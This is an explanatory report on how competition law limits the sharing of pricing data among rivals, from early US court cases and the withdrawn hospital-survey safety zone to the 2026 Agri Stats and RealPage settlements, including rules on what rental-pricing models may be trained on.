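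This fits the reasoning about price cuts in the last section. A public website makes a price cut less profitable by letting a station's rivals discover it sooner, but it can also bring the station more customers while the cut lasts. If few drivers look at the website, rivals' faster response matters more and prices rise. If many do, a station that keeps its price high loses too much business, and prices can fall even though all the stations are watching each other's prices.

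Luco mentions two other cases in which customers did benefit. On Italian motorways, signs showing the prices at nearby stations reduced margins by 20 percent on average. The signs were on drivers' routes, so drivers did not have to look anything up. In Israel, supermarket prices fell several months after the chains had to publish them online.

The Chilean comparison is stronger than the Danish one because Luco had earlier prices and, for a few months, regions without the website. However, the comparison had only four groups of regions, which makes it harder to rule out chance, and the survey covered almost 10 percent of stations in Santiago. The evidence on searching is even weaker. People may search more because prices in their area vary more, and station managers checking on their rivals may have made some of the searches.

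These results matter for the Agri Stats settlement, which would let meat buyers purchase most of the remaining reports. A supermarket chain that negotiates for millions of pounds of chicken has a stronger reason to study the figures than a driver filling one tank. But the Danish builders also had a reason to study them, so opening the data to buyers does not guarantee lower prices.

### Rents and the case for pooled data

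Pooled data can also correct pricing mistakes, as the last section noted. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) quotes RealPage's explanation, from the company's website, that combined, anonymized rent data help the software work out how strongly demand responds to a change in rent. A landlord with one building may have too few new leases to work this out alone.

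Calder-Wang and Kim looked for this benefit, and for signs of coordination, in annual data on rents and occupancy in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The data covered 37,216 buildings by 2019. They used old web pages, press releases and social media to work out when each management company adopted pricing software, and compared adopters' buildings with similar buildings nearby.

During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than buildings without it. Landlords who were coordinating would have kept rents up, so this is strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to weak demand. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, the same buildings had higher rents and more empty apartments. In a boom, the software could have this effect either by helping landlords respond sooner to the stronger market or by coordinating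 rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods to separate the two explanations. If the software only corrects pricing mistakes, as more landlords use it, their rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. Instead, rents were higher and occupancy was lower where more neighbouring buildings used the same software. The number of buildings using a different company's software made no statistically significant difference. Even so, a local increase in costs could produce the same pattern.

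They therefore built a model of how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. For any theory of how landlords behave, the model gives the markup they should charge, and subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives the cost the theory implies. If the theory is right, that cost should not vary with things that affect only markups. On this test, the data fitted better with a theory in which landlords using the same software maximize their combined profit than with one in which each landlord maximizes its own. They found no significant evidence of coordination between landlords using different software.

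The estimated difference between the two theories was $25 a month for each apartment in 2019. The paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month comes to about $1.3 billion. Other estimates are higher, so the size of the markup is much less certain than its direction. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) from the same month give $53 a month. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and estimated it at an average of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

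A PYMNTS article argues that the $25 estimate is small because landlords gain less from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full. It also points out that a landlord may reasonably leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better-paying tenant, so an empty apartment does not prove coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim also know only which company managed each building in 2019, and they assume that it had always done so. They argue that this assumption makes coordination harder to detect, so it probably does not explain their result. They did not see the software's code, and they do not claim that anyone broke the law. Another difficulty is that better information can change rents even when landlords do not collude. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to calculate which rents better information alone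 could explain.

The most important limit for judging input restrictions is that the main study compares buildings with and without software, not software with and without rivals' data. RealPage told customers that conditions within a building mattered much more than a competitor's rents. If so, landlords could keep much of the benefit seen in the recession without access to each other's records. The evidence of coordination is also hard to attribute to rivals' data, because Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of it among users of LRO, a rival program sold by a separate company until RealPage bought it in December 2017. The Justice Department's complaint acknowledged that LRO did not need the same type or quantity of competitors' nonpublic data as RealPage's own software.

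One possible reason is how the software uses its estimates of demand. If one building raises its rent, many tenants can move next door, but if all the buildings that use the software raise their rents together, tenants have fewer places to go. A program will therefore recommend a lower rent if it calculates how tenants would respond to an increase at one building than if it calculates how they would respond to a joint increase. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell which calculation RealPage's software made. Because their data end in 2019, they also cannot show whether rents fell after RealPage changed what data the software was allowed to use.

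## How did competition law set limits on aggregation, age and anonymity?

Courts and agencies set these limits piecemeal. Starting in 1921, American judges compared information exchanges by how much each revealed about individual rivals. In 1993 the US antitrust agencies set numerical thresholds based on the judges' reasoning. They withdrew the thresholds thirty years later, partly because of what software can do with old and averaged data. European authorities have mostly relied on general tests instead. When the Justice Department settled with Agri Stats in 2026, it returned to numerical thresholds, but accepted weaker ones for averages than it had withdrawn.

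### The American court cases

American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, or "per se", so a prosecutor does not have to show that it raised prices. They judge a standalone information exchange under the "rule of reason", which means weighing its actual or likely effects on competition. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on what the data contain and who sees them.

*American Column and Lumber* (1921) concerned 365 hardwood producers who had joined a "Plan" to share information. Members reported every sale to their association daily, with the price and the buyer's name, and reported their production and stocks monthly. The association sent the details to all members, and its manager urged them at meetings not to overproduce. The Supreme Court found a violation of the Sherman Act and remarked that genuine competitors do not report the smallest details of their business to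 each other. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Act does not require firms to compete in ignorance and warning that small mills might merge if they could not share information.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Maple Flooring* (1925), allowing an association of 22 flooring producers to circulate average costs, freight rates and statistics on past sales. The association published the statistics, which left out current price quotations, customers' names and the names of members with surplus stock. Most later tests draw on the differences between this scheme and the hardwood producers' scheme: whether a figure identifies a particular sale or firm, whether the sale is already over, and whether buyers can see the figures too. The schemes also differed in more than their data, because the hardwood producers' manager had pressed them to hold back output and the government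 proved nothing similar about the flooring producers.

In *Container* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes exchanged prices directly rather than through an association report. A firm that wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer would ask, and it expected to answer similar requests in return. The firms had not agreed on prices, new competitors were entering the market and prices were falling. The Supreme Court still found a violation because it concluded that the exchange had kept prices steadier as they fell.

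*Gypsum* (1978) was a criminal case against makers of plasterboard who had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering specific customers. The Supreme Court decided it mainly on the question of criminal intent, but also explained how to judge an exchange of prices. Such an exchange is not illegal per se, and the structure of the industry and the nature of the information help to identify a harmful one. The Court added that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential for harm.

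In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit, dismissed by a trial judge, against fourteen oil and petrochemical companies that had exchanged data on what they paid their employees. The data appeared somewhat aggregated, but this did not protect the companies because the court concluded that they could effectively break the aggregates down. The court ruled on what the employees had alleged and did not find that the exchange had lowered anyone's pay.

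In *Todd*, Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, also considered the number of firms. She reasoned that a very small group may be able to coordinate without an elaborate data exchange, so groups that need one are often larger. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, relied on this argument in a speech that helped to end the agencies' numerical rules. In the speech, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks* (2023), she pointed out that courts have never confined harmful exchanges to industries with only a few firms. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, because the difficulty of coordinating makes good data more useful to a larger group.

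### The safety zone

Lawyers could learn from the cases which features mattered, but not how old or how aggregated data had to be. So a hospital that wanted to compare its nurses' pay with other hospitals' could not tell in advance whether a survey would lead to a lawsuit. In 1993 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the antitrust laws, published six policy statements on health care. One covered exchanges of price and cost information among hospitals (Justice Department, *Department of Justice and FTC Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, 1993).

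The agencies later extended this policy to other health-care providers. The Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* on such exchanges created a safety zone for written surveys of prices or pay. The agencies would not challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a government agency, a consultant or a trade association, managed it.
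- The participants' data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 percent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Recipients could not identify the prices or pay of any particular provider.

The last condition applied in addition to the numerical requirements. A survey with five contributors was still outside the zone if local hospital managers could recognize one another in the results.

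A survey outside the zone was not necessarily illegal. The agencies would ask whether any harm to competition outweighed the benefits. They accepted that surveys can help providers set competitive prices and offer pay that attracts good staff, but considered exchanges of future prices or pay very likely to be anticompetitive. An unsure provider could describe its planned survey and ask the agencies for an opinion, which they promised within 90 days of receiving the necessary information.

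Other industries also adopted the conditions. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) describes the statements as widely used guidance for competitors exchanging information. A trade association could use them as a checklist for a data hub by waiting three months, counting the contributors, checking their shares and removing the names.

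### What a firm can learn from an average

The limits on contributors matter because every contributor already knows one of the numbers in the average. Let A be the published average, weighted by sales. A firm with share s and price p can remove its own figure and calculate the average of its rivals:

(A − s × p) / (1 − s).

Suppose three firms have 70, 20 and 10 percent of a market and charge $1.00, $1.20 and $1.10 a pound. The average price, weighted by market share, is 0.70 + 0.24 + 0.11 = $1.05. The 20 percent firm can subtract its own 0.24 and divide the remaining 0.81 by its rivals' combined share, 0.80, to get their average price of $1.0125. This is close to the largest rival's price of $1.00 because that rival makes 87.5 percent of the remaining sales. The table compares this result with the result for a market of five firms.

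| | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (percent) | 70, 20, 10 | 25, 25, 20, 15, 15 |
| Prices (dollars) | 1.00, 1.20, 1.10 | 1.00, 1.20, 1.10, 1.05, 1.15 |
| Published average | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Average after the second firm removes its own figure | 1.0125 | 1.067 |
| Largest rival's weight in that average | 87.5 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Largest rival's actual price | 1.00 | 1.00 |

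The firm learns far less in the five-firm market, though the difference between $1.0125 and $1.067 may look small. Suppose it knows only that everyone charges between $0.90 and $1.30. With three firms, it can work out that the largest rival's price is between about $0.97 and $1.03, whatever the smallest firm charges. With five, the largest rival could be charging anything from $0.90 to $1.30, so the firm learns nothing new about that rival from the average. It still learns that its own price of $1.20 is well above the rest, and some meat processors used this kind of knowledge to find prices they could raise.

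A minimum number of contributors does not guarantee this protection, which depends on how much of the remainder one rival supplies after the recipient removes its own data. Suppose five firms have shares of 50, 46, 2, 1 and 1 percent. The 46 percent firm can remove its own figure, leaving an average in which the 50 percent firm has a weight of almost 93 percent. With a 25 percent cap, no rival can supply more than one third of the remainder, because even a recipient with 25 percent leaves 75 percent for the others. The cap therefore protected hospitals more than the requirement of five contributors did.

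The calculation assumes that the firm knows its share of the data and that all the contributors' figures are accurate. It also recovers only a past price. The safety zone therefore combined the rules on aggregation with a rule on age, so that any competitor's price a survey did reveal would at least be more than three months old.

### Why the agencies withdrew the safety zone

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements on 3 February 2023, the day after Mekki's speech. The FTC did the same on 14 July, by a vote of 3 to 0. Both agencies considered the statements outdated after three decades of change in health care, and the Justice Department called them "overly permissive" on information sharing.

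Mekki objected to three of the conditions. She argued that a third-party manager does not make an exchange safe, because using one can have the same effect as a direct exchange among competitors, and sometimes a worse one. Nor does having five contributors guarantee safety, particularly if together they hold a large share of the market. She also thought that data aggregation, machine learning and pricing algorithms had weakened the assumption that three-month-old data have little competitive value. She compared keeping the safety zone to applying specifications for audio cassettes to digital streaming.

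Her argument about algorithms went further than the age rule. She argued that software can draw conclusions about a competitor's strategy from huge quantities of "stale" and "aggregated" data, so the distinctions between past and current data and between aggregated and individual data may break down. A plausible reason is that old data can reveal habits. A landlord's rent from last year may be obsolete, but a year of its rents and vacancies could show how quickly it cuts rents when apartments stand empty. That pattern remains useful as long as the landlord keeps the same habits, even after the individual rents are out of date.

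Mekki's speech offered better evidence against relying on the number of contributors as a safeguard than against relying on the age of the data. She cited a 2022 settlement over the exchange of wage information in the poultry industry, where the government alleged that at least 15 processors had taken part, and cases against more than a dozen groups of television stations. These support her point that exchanges can be harmful in less concentrated markets. She did not name an industry where software had reconstructed a rival's strategy from old averages. In the one real case she gave involving an algorithm, online sellers of wall posters had used software to carry out a conspiracy. She also said that several studies had found that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion, but that can happen without old data.

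The agencies also complained that firms had relied on the safety zone in industries it was never meant for, including to share wage and benefit information with other employers, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements*. Any numerical rule that looks as if it applies everywhere has this weakness. The agencies chose the numbers for hospital surveys, but a meat processor could not tell from "five contributors, three months" that its own market might need different ones.

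After the withdrawal, companies no longer had the assurance that the government would not normally challenge a survey that met the conditions. The FTC instead referred companies to general antitrust principles, past enforcement and case-by-case decisions. The withdrawal did not make all these surveys illegal, because guidance does not bind courts and the case law stayed the same.

The agencies then also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, issued in 2000, in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, but they did not publish a draft. The Justice Department acknowledged in its announcement that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. The agencies were still working on an update in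 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wants the agencies to restore safety zones. Its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that clear safe harbours make the law easier to administer and cheaper to comply with. Lower compliance costs matter because a survey that helps a hospital fill nursing posts is worth little if the legal advice costs more than the survey. The arithmetic of averages also suggests that the agencies discarded some useful protection. Mekki's objections undermine the idea that meeting the numerical thresholds is enough, but a survey that fails them will usually reveal more than one that meets them.

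Daniel Glad, an acting deputy head of the Antitrust Division, said in a 2026 speech that the law treats exchanging information through a common algorithm like exchanging it in a hotel suite. "Software cannot launder collusion," Glad said. He also advised companies to find out what data their pricing tools use and where the results go, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). This advice does not include a standard for how old or how aggregated the data must be.

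### The European tests

European competition law prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition "by object" or "by effect". A restriction by object is so harmful by nature that an authority does not have to prove its effects, somewhat like a per se violation in the United States. For other exchanges of information, the authority has to show actual or likely effects.

The leading case on effects, *John Deere*, concerned an exchange of sales data among tractor suppliers in the United Kingdom. Eight suppliers, which together held almost nine tenths of the market, received data from the forms buyers used to register new tractors. Each could see its rivals' sales by model and by small area, down to a single dealer's territory. Although the data contained no prices, the European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision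 in 1998.

The courts accepted that transparency can strengthen competition in a market with many sellers, but reasoned that in the concentrated tractor market, precise and frequent sales figures removed the remaining uncertainty about rivals' behaviour. If a supplier offered discounts in one district and sold more tractors, the others could see it and respond. The Commission did not have to show that tractor prices had risen, because likely effects were enough.

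The Commission treated data on an individual supplier's sales as historic once they were more than a year old, and did not regard exchanging such data as a restriction of competition. The proposed RealPage judgment sets the same one-year threshold for rivals' data used in training, but the Commission was judging sales figures for people to read, not records from which software could learn patterns.

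The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no fixed age for data, such as one year, and no minimum number of contributors. They suggest, for example, that data may count as historic when they are several times older than the industry's usual contracts or pricing cycle. That would mean waiting several years for data on apartments let on 12-month leases, but perhaps only a few weeks for data on petrol stations that change their prices daily. This approach adapts better to different markets than a single number does, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about what "several times" requires. The guidelines also recognize that competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly, through a shared algorithm.

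The age of data matters most when the information is about the future. In *Banco BPN* (2024), the Court of Justice considered an exchange of information among Portuguese banks that had lasted more than ten years. The banks told each other the monthly volumes of their new loans and their lending terms, including their "spreads", the margins they add to a reference interest rate. Some of these terms had not yet come into force. No one had shown that the banks also agreed on what to charge.

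The Court held that an exchange of this kind can be a restriction by object even if it stands alone. In a concentrated market with barriers to entry, it was enough that the banks had revealed the spreads they intended to apply, and an authority would not have to prove that borrowers paid more. The ruling does not treat every exchange of past figures this way. For those, the detail and age of the figures and the structure of the market still matter. In the safety zone policy, the US agencies took a similar view of exchanges of future prices, though they described them only as very likely to be anticompetitive.

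### The terms for Agri Stats

The proposed Agri Stats judgment bans some data completely and limits the rest. Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and may not disclose other data on meat prices, even as averages or without names. Because of the reports' history, the government insisted on ending them rather than modifying them. Requiring only that the data be older or more aggregated would have left processors with a tool designed to point out low prices.

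The judgment also restricts what data Agri Stats may hold. With an exception for its subsidiary's price reports, it may receive sales data only to show a processor its own figures and to calculate profits for a separate set of reports. Those data must not identify meat buyers, and the account managers who advise processors must not have access to the data.

Agri Stats may continue to report on matters such as production, costs and labour, but in most cases only as totals, industry averages or averages for each quartile of participants. It may no longer name the participants, rank them or state how many contributed to a figure. This makes it harder for a processor to learn about its rivals by subtracting its own data, since it cannot be sure whose data remain. But Agri Stats may disclose roughly what percentage of national production a report covers. A processor can then use its own output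 to estimate its share of the data, and in an industry with few large companies it may guess who supplied the rest.

In reports that cover at least half of US sales in the relevant segment, each total or average must contain data from at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70 percent of the data in the report. The three-firm example, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, would just pass. For reports that cover less than half, the only minimum in the judgment is the general requirement to combine data from more than one contributor. An average of two firms could therefore be allowed, although either firm could use it to work out the other's figure if it knew there were only two.

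A different rule applies to averages for each quarter of the participants, which need data from at least three facilities but not from three companies. If one processor owned the three lowest-cost facilities in a report, the average for the lowest-cost quarter could describe that processor's costs alone. The main protection would then be the ban on naming participants.

The judgment requires data to be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect production decisions to be at least 90 days old. Agri Stats may therefore include February's figures in a report from 1 April, when they are between 32 and 59 days old. That is almost the same delay as in its existing monthly reports, so the 45-day limit mainly affects the weekly ones.

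Data on production decisions needs a longer delay before it is shared because it reveals future supply. A breeder chick takes roughly six months to start laying, and her eggs take three weeks to hatch. The chickens that hatch then need about six weeks or more to grow before they are eaten. So 90-day-old figures on breeder chicks can still indicate supply about five months ahead. Processors will see these figures only in combined form, so they may be able to tell that the industry is expanding but not which company is expanding.

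Anyone in the United States must be able to buy most of the remaining reports. Agri Stats may not require other customers to contribute data or charge them more than the average price that single-plant processors pay. A new customer can buy one month's report before committing to an annual subscription. Agri Stats may reserve some performance measures for contributors, such as how densely farms stocked animals that are no longer in production. The government explains in the Federal Register that it had no evidence that this information could harm competition.

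Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep publishing its existing price reports. These are less detailed and were already available to buyers as well as processors, so they "were not the focus of the case", according to the Justice Department. A new product category must normally meet the five-processor minimum and the 50 percent cap described earlier, measured over the previous three months, and three buyers that are not processors must have requested it. The company may not compare a processor's prices with those in the reports, but the processor can make that comparison itself.

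The table sets out the limits in each of these regimes.

| Regime | Minimum contributors | Largest permitted share | Age | Other conditions or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maple Flooring*, US, 1925 | None set; 22 firms took part | None set | Completed sales | No customer names; figures public |
| US safety zone, 1993 to 2023 | 5 | 25 percent | More than 3 months | Third-party manager; no identifiable provider |
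| UK tractor exchange, EU decision of 1992 | Firms saw each other's individual sales | None set | Individual sales historic after 1 year | Highly concentrated market |
| EU guidelines, 2023 | No fixed number | No fixed share | Depends on contracts and pricing cycles | Case-by-case assessment |
| *Banco BPN*, EU, 2024 | No number set | No share set | Intended future terms can restrict competition by object | Concentrated market with barriers to entry |
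| Agri Stats sales reports, 2026 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Applies even to averages |
| Other Agri Stats reports, 2026 | 3, if the report covers half or more of US sales | 70 percent, with the same condition | 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions | No names or rankings; most reports on sale to anyone |
| New price categories at Express Markets, 2026 | 5 | 50 percent | No separate limit | Requests from 3 buyers; on sale to anyone |

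The thresholds for Agri Stats' remaining reports are weaker than those in the safety zone, even though the agencies had withdrawn the safety zone for being too permissive. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a hospital survey in the safety zone could cover prices while Agri Stats may no longer report sales prices, and because the government also relies on public access and the removal of plant-level data. But the government does not explain why a 70 percent cap is enough, and a company can infer a good deal about a rival's next price from the rival's costs.

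Campaigners against monopoly wanted stricter limits. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project complains that Agri Stats may continue to issue sales reports. The judgment contradicts this, although Express Markets' price reports may continue. The group's objection that processors will still learn how they compare with competitors is better founded. Agri Stats may not give a processor its exact rank, but may tell it which quarter of the participants it falls into. It may also keep sending consultants to competing processors, as long as they do not use pricing data to give advice.

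Agri Stats has had to follow the terms without waiting for a final judgment, under an interim order that the court approved on 18 May 2026. According to the copy published by the Minnesota Attorney General, whose state joined the suit, the ban on sales reports and the limits on the age of data applied as soon as the parties signed. Agri Stats had 90 days from the court's approval, until mid-August, to comply with the rules on averages, participants' names and public access. The judgment was still a proposal when the government published it for comment in June, and the government's notices do not record that the court has entered it. *Chicken Settlement Payment Date Update (October 2026)* (Levine, 2026) reports that on 1 September a court gave final approval to a different Agri Stats settlement, with consumers who had bought chicken. That approval did not bring the government's judgment into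 force.

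## How does the RealPage judgment apply these limits to a trained model?

The RealPage judgment restricts data more strictly at runtime than in training. When the software recommends a rent for one owner's building, it generally may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings. RealPage may train its models on those data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease, with further limits on rents and geography. The judgment also restricts software features that could push rents up regardless of the data the software uses. The government proposed these terms in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

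### What the software did with landlords' data

RealPage sells three pricing products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar take applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords' property management programs. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses figures that each landlord types in.

AIRM relies on the three trained models. AI Demand predicts applications, and the two AI Supply models predict renewals. AI Supply I makes its prediction before the landlord has approved a renewal offer, while AI Supply II does so afterwards and can therefore take the proposed rent into account. At runtime, AIRM combines these predictions with other information to estimate how many apartments will become vacant and how many people will want them.

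The complaint alleged that AIRM and YieldStar used rivals' confidential data both to train models and to recommend rents. It based its claim that the software aligned landlords' pricing partly on a range of market rents calculated from competitors' data. The software would not recommend a rent below this range but could recommend one above it, limits the complaint called a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling".

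The government also brought a monopoly claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Justice Department explains in its impact statement that RealPage had collected so much confidential data that other software firms could not compete with it unless they made similar arrangements with landlords. The data limits are therefore also meant to help rival products that work without competing landlords' confidential data.

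### The ban at runtime

The runtime rule depends on who owns a building, not who manages it. If one company manages two buildings for different owners, the software may not use nonpublic data from one to price apartments in the other, but an owner with buildings in ten cities may pool data from all of them.

At runtime, the software may not use a rival's rents, however old they are. The ban also covers a rival's settings in the software, such as the largest daily increase it allows, because these would reveal how the rival plans to price.

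A separate rule stops RealPage from showing landlords other owners' nonpublic data in its pricing software, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". The old safety zone let a survey report an average of five hospitals' prices after three months, but RealPage may not give its pricing clients even an average of fifty buildings' actual rents, apart from some old survey data. Its advisers may not pass on other owners' nonpublic data when they help a landlord set rents, and the company may not host discussions among its clients about pricing strategies or about market trends based on nonpublic data.

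RealPage may keep collecting the data. It needs each owner's current records to price that owner's apartments, and it can use older records from all its clients for training.

### What the models may still learn

RealPage may train a model on a record about another owner's building only if the record is at least 12 months old and the lease is no longer in effect. Suppose a tenant signed a 15-month lease that began on 1 January 2025. By 1 February 2026 the record is 13 months old, but RealPage still may not train on it, because the lease runs until the end of March.

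The Justice Department based these conditions on figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7 percent of leases run longer. The judgment therefore lets RealPage treat all the leases in a stored copy of a database as inactive if the copy is at least 16 months old when RealPage puts a model into use.

The shortcut lets in a few leases that are still running. A two-year lease signed just before RealPage made the copy would have about eight months left. Such leases must be rare, since few run longer than a year and only some of those run longer than 16 months. A more common weakness is that many tenants renew. RealPage may train on the old lease once it has ended, but last year's rent is often a fair guide to what the same tenant pays now.

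Twelve months is also much shorter than the several years the European guidelines would suggest for such leases. But the judgment applies its 12-month limit only to training, and it further limits what the models can learn.

The judgment restricts rent data more tightly than other data. RealPage may use other owners' nonpublic rent data only to train AI Supply II, not to calculate a market rent or rank a building against its competitors. AI Supply II gets the exception because it has to learn how tenants respond to renewal offers, which landlords do not advertise. AI Demand can still learn from asking rents, which are public.

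The judgment also limits the geographic detail a model may learn. The three existing models may learn differences between states but not within them. For example, a model could learn that tenants in Texas renew more often than tenants in Ohio, but not that tenants in Austin accept larger rent increases than tenants in Dallas. Any new model trained on other owners' nonpublic data may learn only nationwide patterns.

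The government allowed state-level patterns partly because states "tend to be larger" than the largest local rental market in the complaint. This reasoning fails for Rhode Island and for the District of Columbia, which the judgment defines as a State. All of Rhode Island lies within the Providence metropolitan area, and the District is only part of the Washington metropolitan area, so a statewide pattern for either would describe a local market or part of one.

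RealPage must retrain any model that does not meet these conditions, since deleting the old records would not remove the patterns the model learned from them. The new version may still use a building's own rent history at runtime, and that history may include years of rents that landlords set with the old software. If the old recommendations raised rents, some of that effect could persist for a while even after retraining.

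### Why training gets a looser rule

A simplified renewal model shows the difference. Suppose that, in old leases from many owners, 80 percent of tenants renewed when their rent stayed the same, and each 1 percent increase reduced the renewal rate by 3 percentage points. A tenant now pays $2,000 a month. If the tenant leaves, the landlord expects to average only $1,600 a month over the next year, because the apartment will sit empty until the landlord finds someone new.

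If the landlord raises the rent by x percent, expected monthly income is

(0.80 − 0.03x)(2,000 + 20x) + (0.20 + 0.03x) × 1,600.

The first part is the chance of renewal multiplied by the new rent, and the second is the chance of a vacancy multiplied by $1,600. Income is highest when x is about 3.3, so the software recommends roughly $2,067.

Suppose the software also has a rival's private records, which show that the building across the street is about to raise its renewal rents sharply. The tenant has fewer good alternatives, so each 1 percent increase might reduce the chance of renewal by only 2.5 points. The best increase is then 6 percent, and the recommendation rises to $2,120. The judgment allows RealPage to learn the original 3-point figure from old leases but bars it from using the rival's plans.

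This distinction addresses the problem of landlords watching each other for price cuts. A landlord cannot learn from a statewide pattern in leases that ended long ago that the building next door cut its rent this week. But the 3-point figure still comes partly from competitors' confidential data, and a landlord with one building might have too few renewals to calculate it alone. One of the Justice Department's guiding principles is that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' nonpublic data. Its training rule compromises on that principle, and the department describes the rule as "minimizing" competitive concerns, not removing them.

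The rule also only partly addresses Mekki's worry that software could use old data to learn a competitor's strategy. The geographic limits keep a model from learning about one city, but no similar limit keeps it from learning about one owner. A model could in principle learn from year-old leases that a particular national landlord offers large discounts every winter. RealPage's models may not do this, and predicting whether a tenant will renew does not obviously require it.

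The limits may also have a drawback. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argues that models trained without recent local data would probably be worse at predicting a fall in demand. That could weaken the benefit that Calder-Wang and Kim observed during the recession. But the software can still use a building's own recent inquiries and applications at runtime, so it is unlikely to miss a local slump, though it may detect one somewhat later than it would with everyone's data.

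The table shows how the main data rules differ by stage.

| | Training | Runtime | Disclosure to other landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other owners' nonpublic data | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease, with limits on rents and geography | Barred, except for some new buildings and old surveys | Barred, except for old surveys |
| Data that a landlord types in about rivals | Barred at any age | Outside the ban | Barred |
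| Public data that RealPage gathers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### New buildings and old surveys

A new building has no rental history, so the software cannot estimate how demand for its apartments changes with the rent. RealPage instead uses "surrogate data" from another building. The judgment allows RealPage to use another owner's nonpublic data for this purpose at runtime, but only if the new building's owner has no comparable building of its own. RealPage must stop using the other owner's data once the new building has two years of its own.

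The borrowed data must come from a different core-based statistical area, roughly a different metropolitan area. A new building in Atlanta could use data from one in Denver, for example. The judgment sets a minimum age for training data but not for these data, where it relies on distance instead. RealPage also may not use the same Denver data for a competing owner's building in Atlanta. If it did, the software would assume that demand at both buildings responded to rents in the same way, and the two landlords might receive similar recommendations even though neither had information about the other.

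The same reasoning applies to "synthetic curves", which are estimates of how demand or supply responds to rents. RealPage can create these curves without lease records or nonpublic data, but it may not use the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area. This input restriction is unusual because it covers information that isn't confidential, out of concern that competing landlords would rely on the same curve.

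The other exception covers market surveys. RealPage and landlords used to call or email competing buildings to ask about rents and occupancy, and the software used the answers to estimate where a building stood in its market. RealPage may no longer run such surveys for its pricing products, but it may make limited use of answers collected up to 30 September 2024. The Justice Department says this avoids disrupting parts of the software that pose no threat to competition. The newest answers were almost 14 months old when the government proposed the judgment, and they become less useful as they age.

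### Limits on how the software sets rents

The government did not rely on data rules alone. Some of the features in its complaint could raise rents even if the software used only a landlord's own records.

One is the "governor", which limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. Suppose the software could raise a $2,000 rent by 3 percent in a day but lower it by only 1 percent. The rent could rise to $2,060 overnight and then take three days to fall back. The judgment requires the same percentage limit in both directions, and the landlord must choose it. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations go as far below the market range as above it, which removes the difference between the hard floor and the soft ceiling.

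Another feature could lower the software's target for the number of apartments to fill. If the target is only eight in a building with ten vacancies, the software can recommend a higher rent. RealPage may no longer reduce this target, except to round it to a whole number. The software may still raise its recommended rent when a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, but only by using that building's own information.

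The remaining rules concern pressure to accept recommendations. Landlords must set their own limits before the software can accept recommendations automatically. RealPage may not make recommendations harder to reject, reward landlords for accepting them, or reward its own staff for persuading landlords to accept them.

These rules make it easier for a landlord to reject a recommendation, but a rejected recommendation can still influence the rent. A landlord who had planned to charge $2,000 might see a recommendation of $2,200 and settle on $2,100. RealPage would count that as a rejection, yet the tenant would pay $100 more. The American Antitrust Institute therefore considers the gap between the recommended and final rent a better measure of the software's influence than the acceptance rate. The judgment does not limit that gap. The institute also doubts that the data limits would stop RealPage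 from giving competitors common pricing rules, a problem that can arise even with public data.

### Data that landlords type in

The institute's most specific objection concerns "Owner Inputted Data", meaning data about another owner's building that a landlord enters into the software. For example, a landlord might phone a competitor, learn what its tenants actually pay, and type in the answer. The runtime ban covers "Unaffiliated Property Data", but the judgment expressly excludes Owner Inputted Data from that category, so the software may use the competitor's rents when it recommends rents to that landlord.

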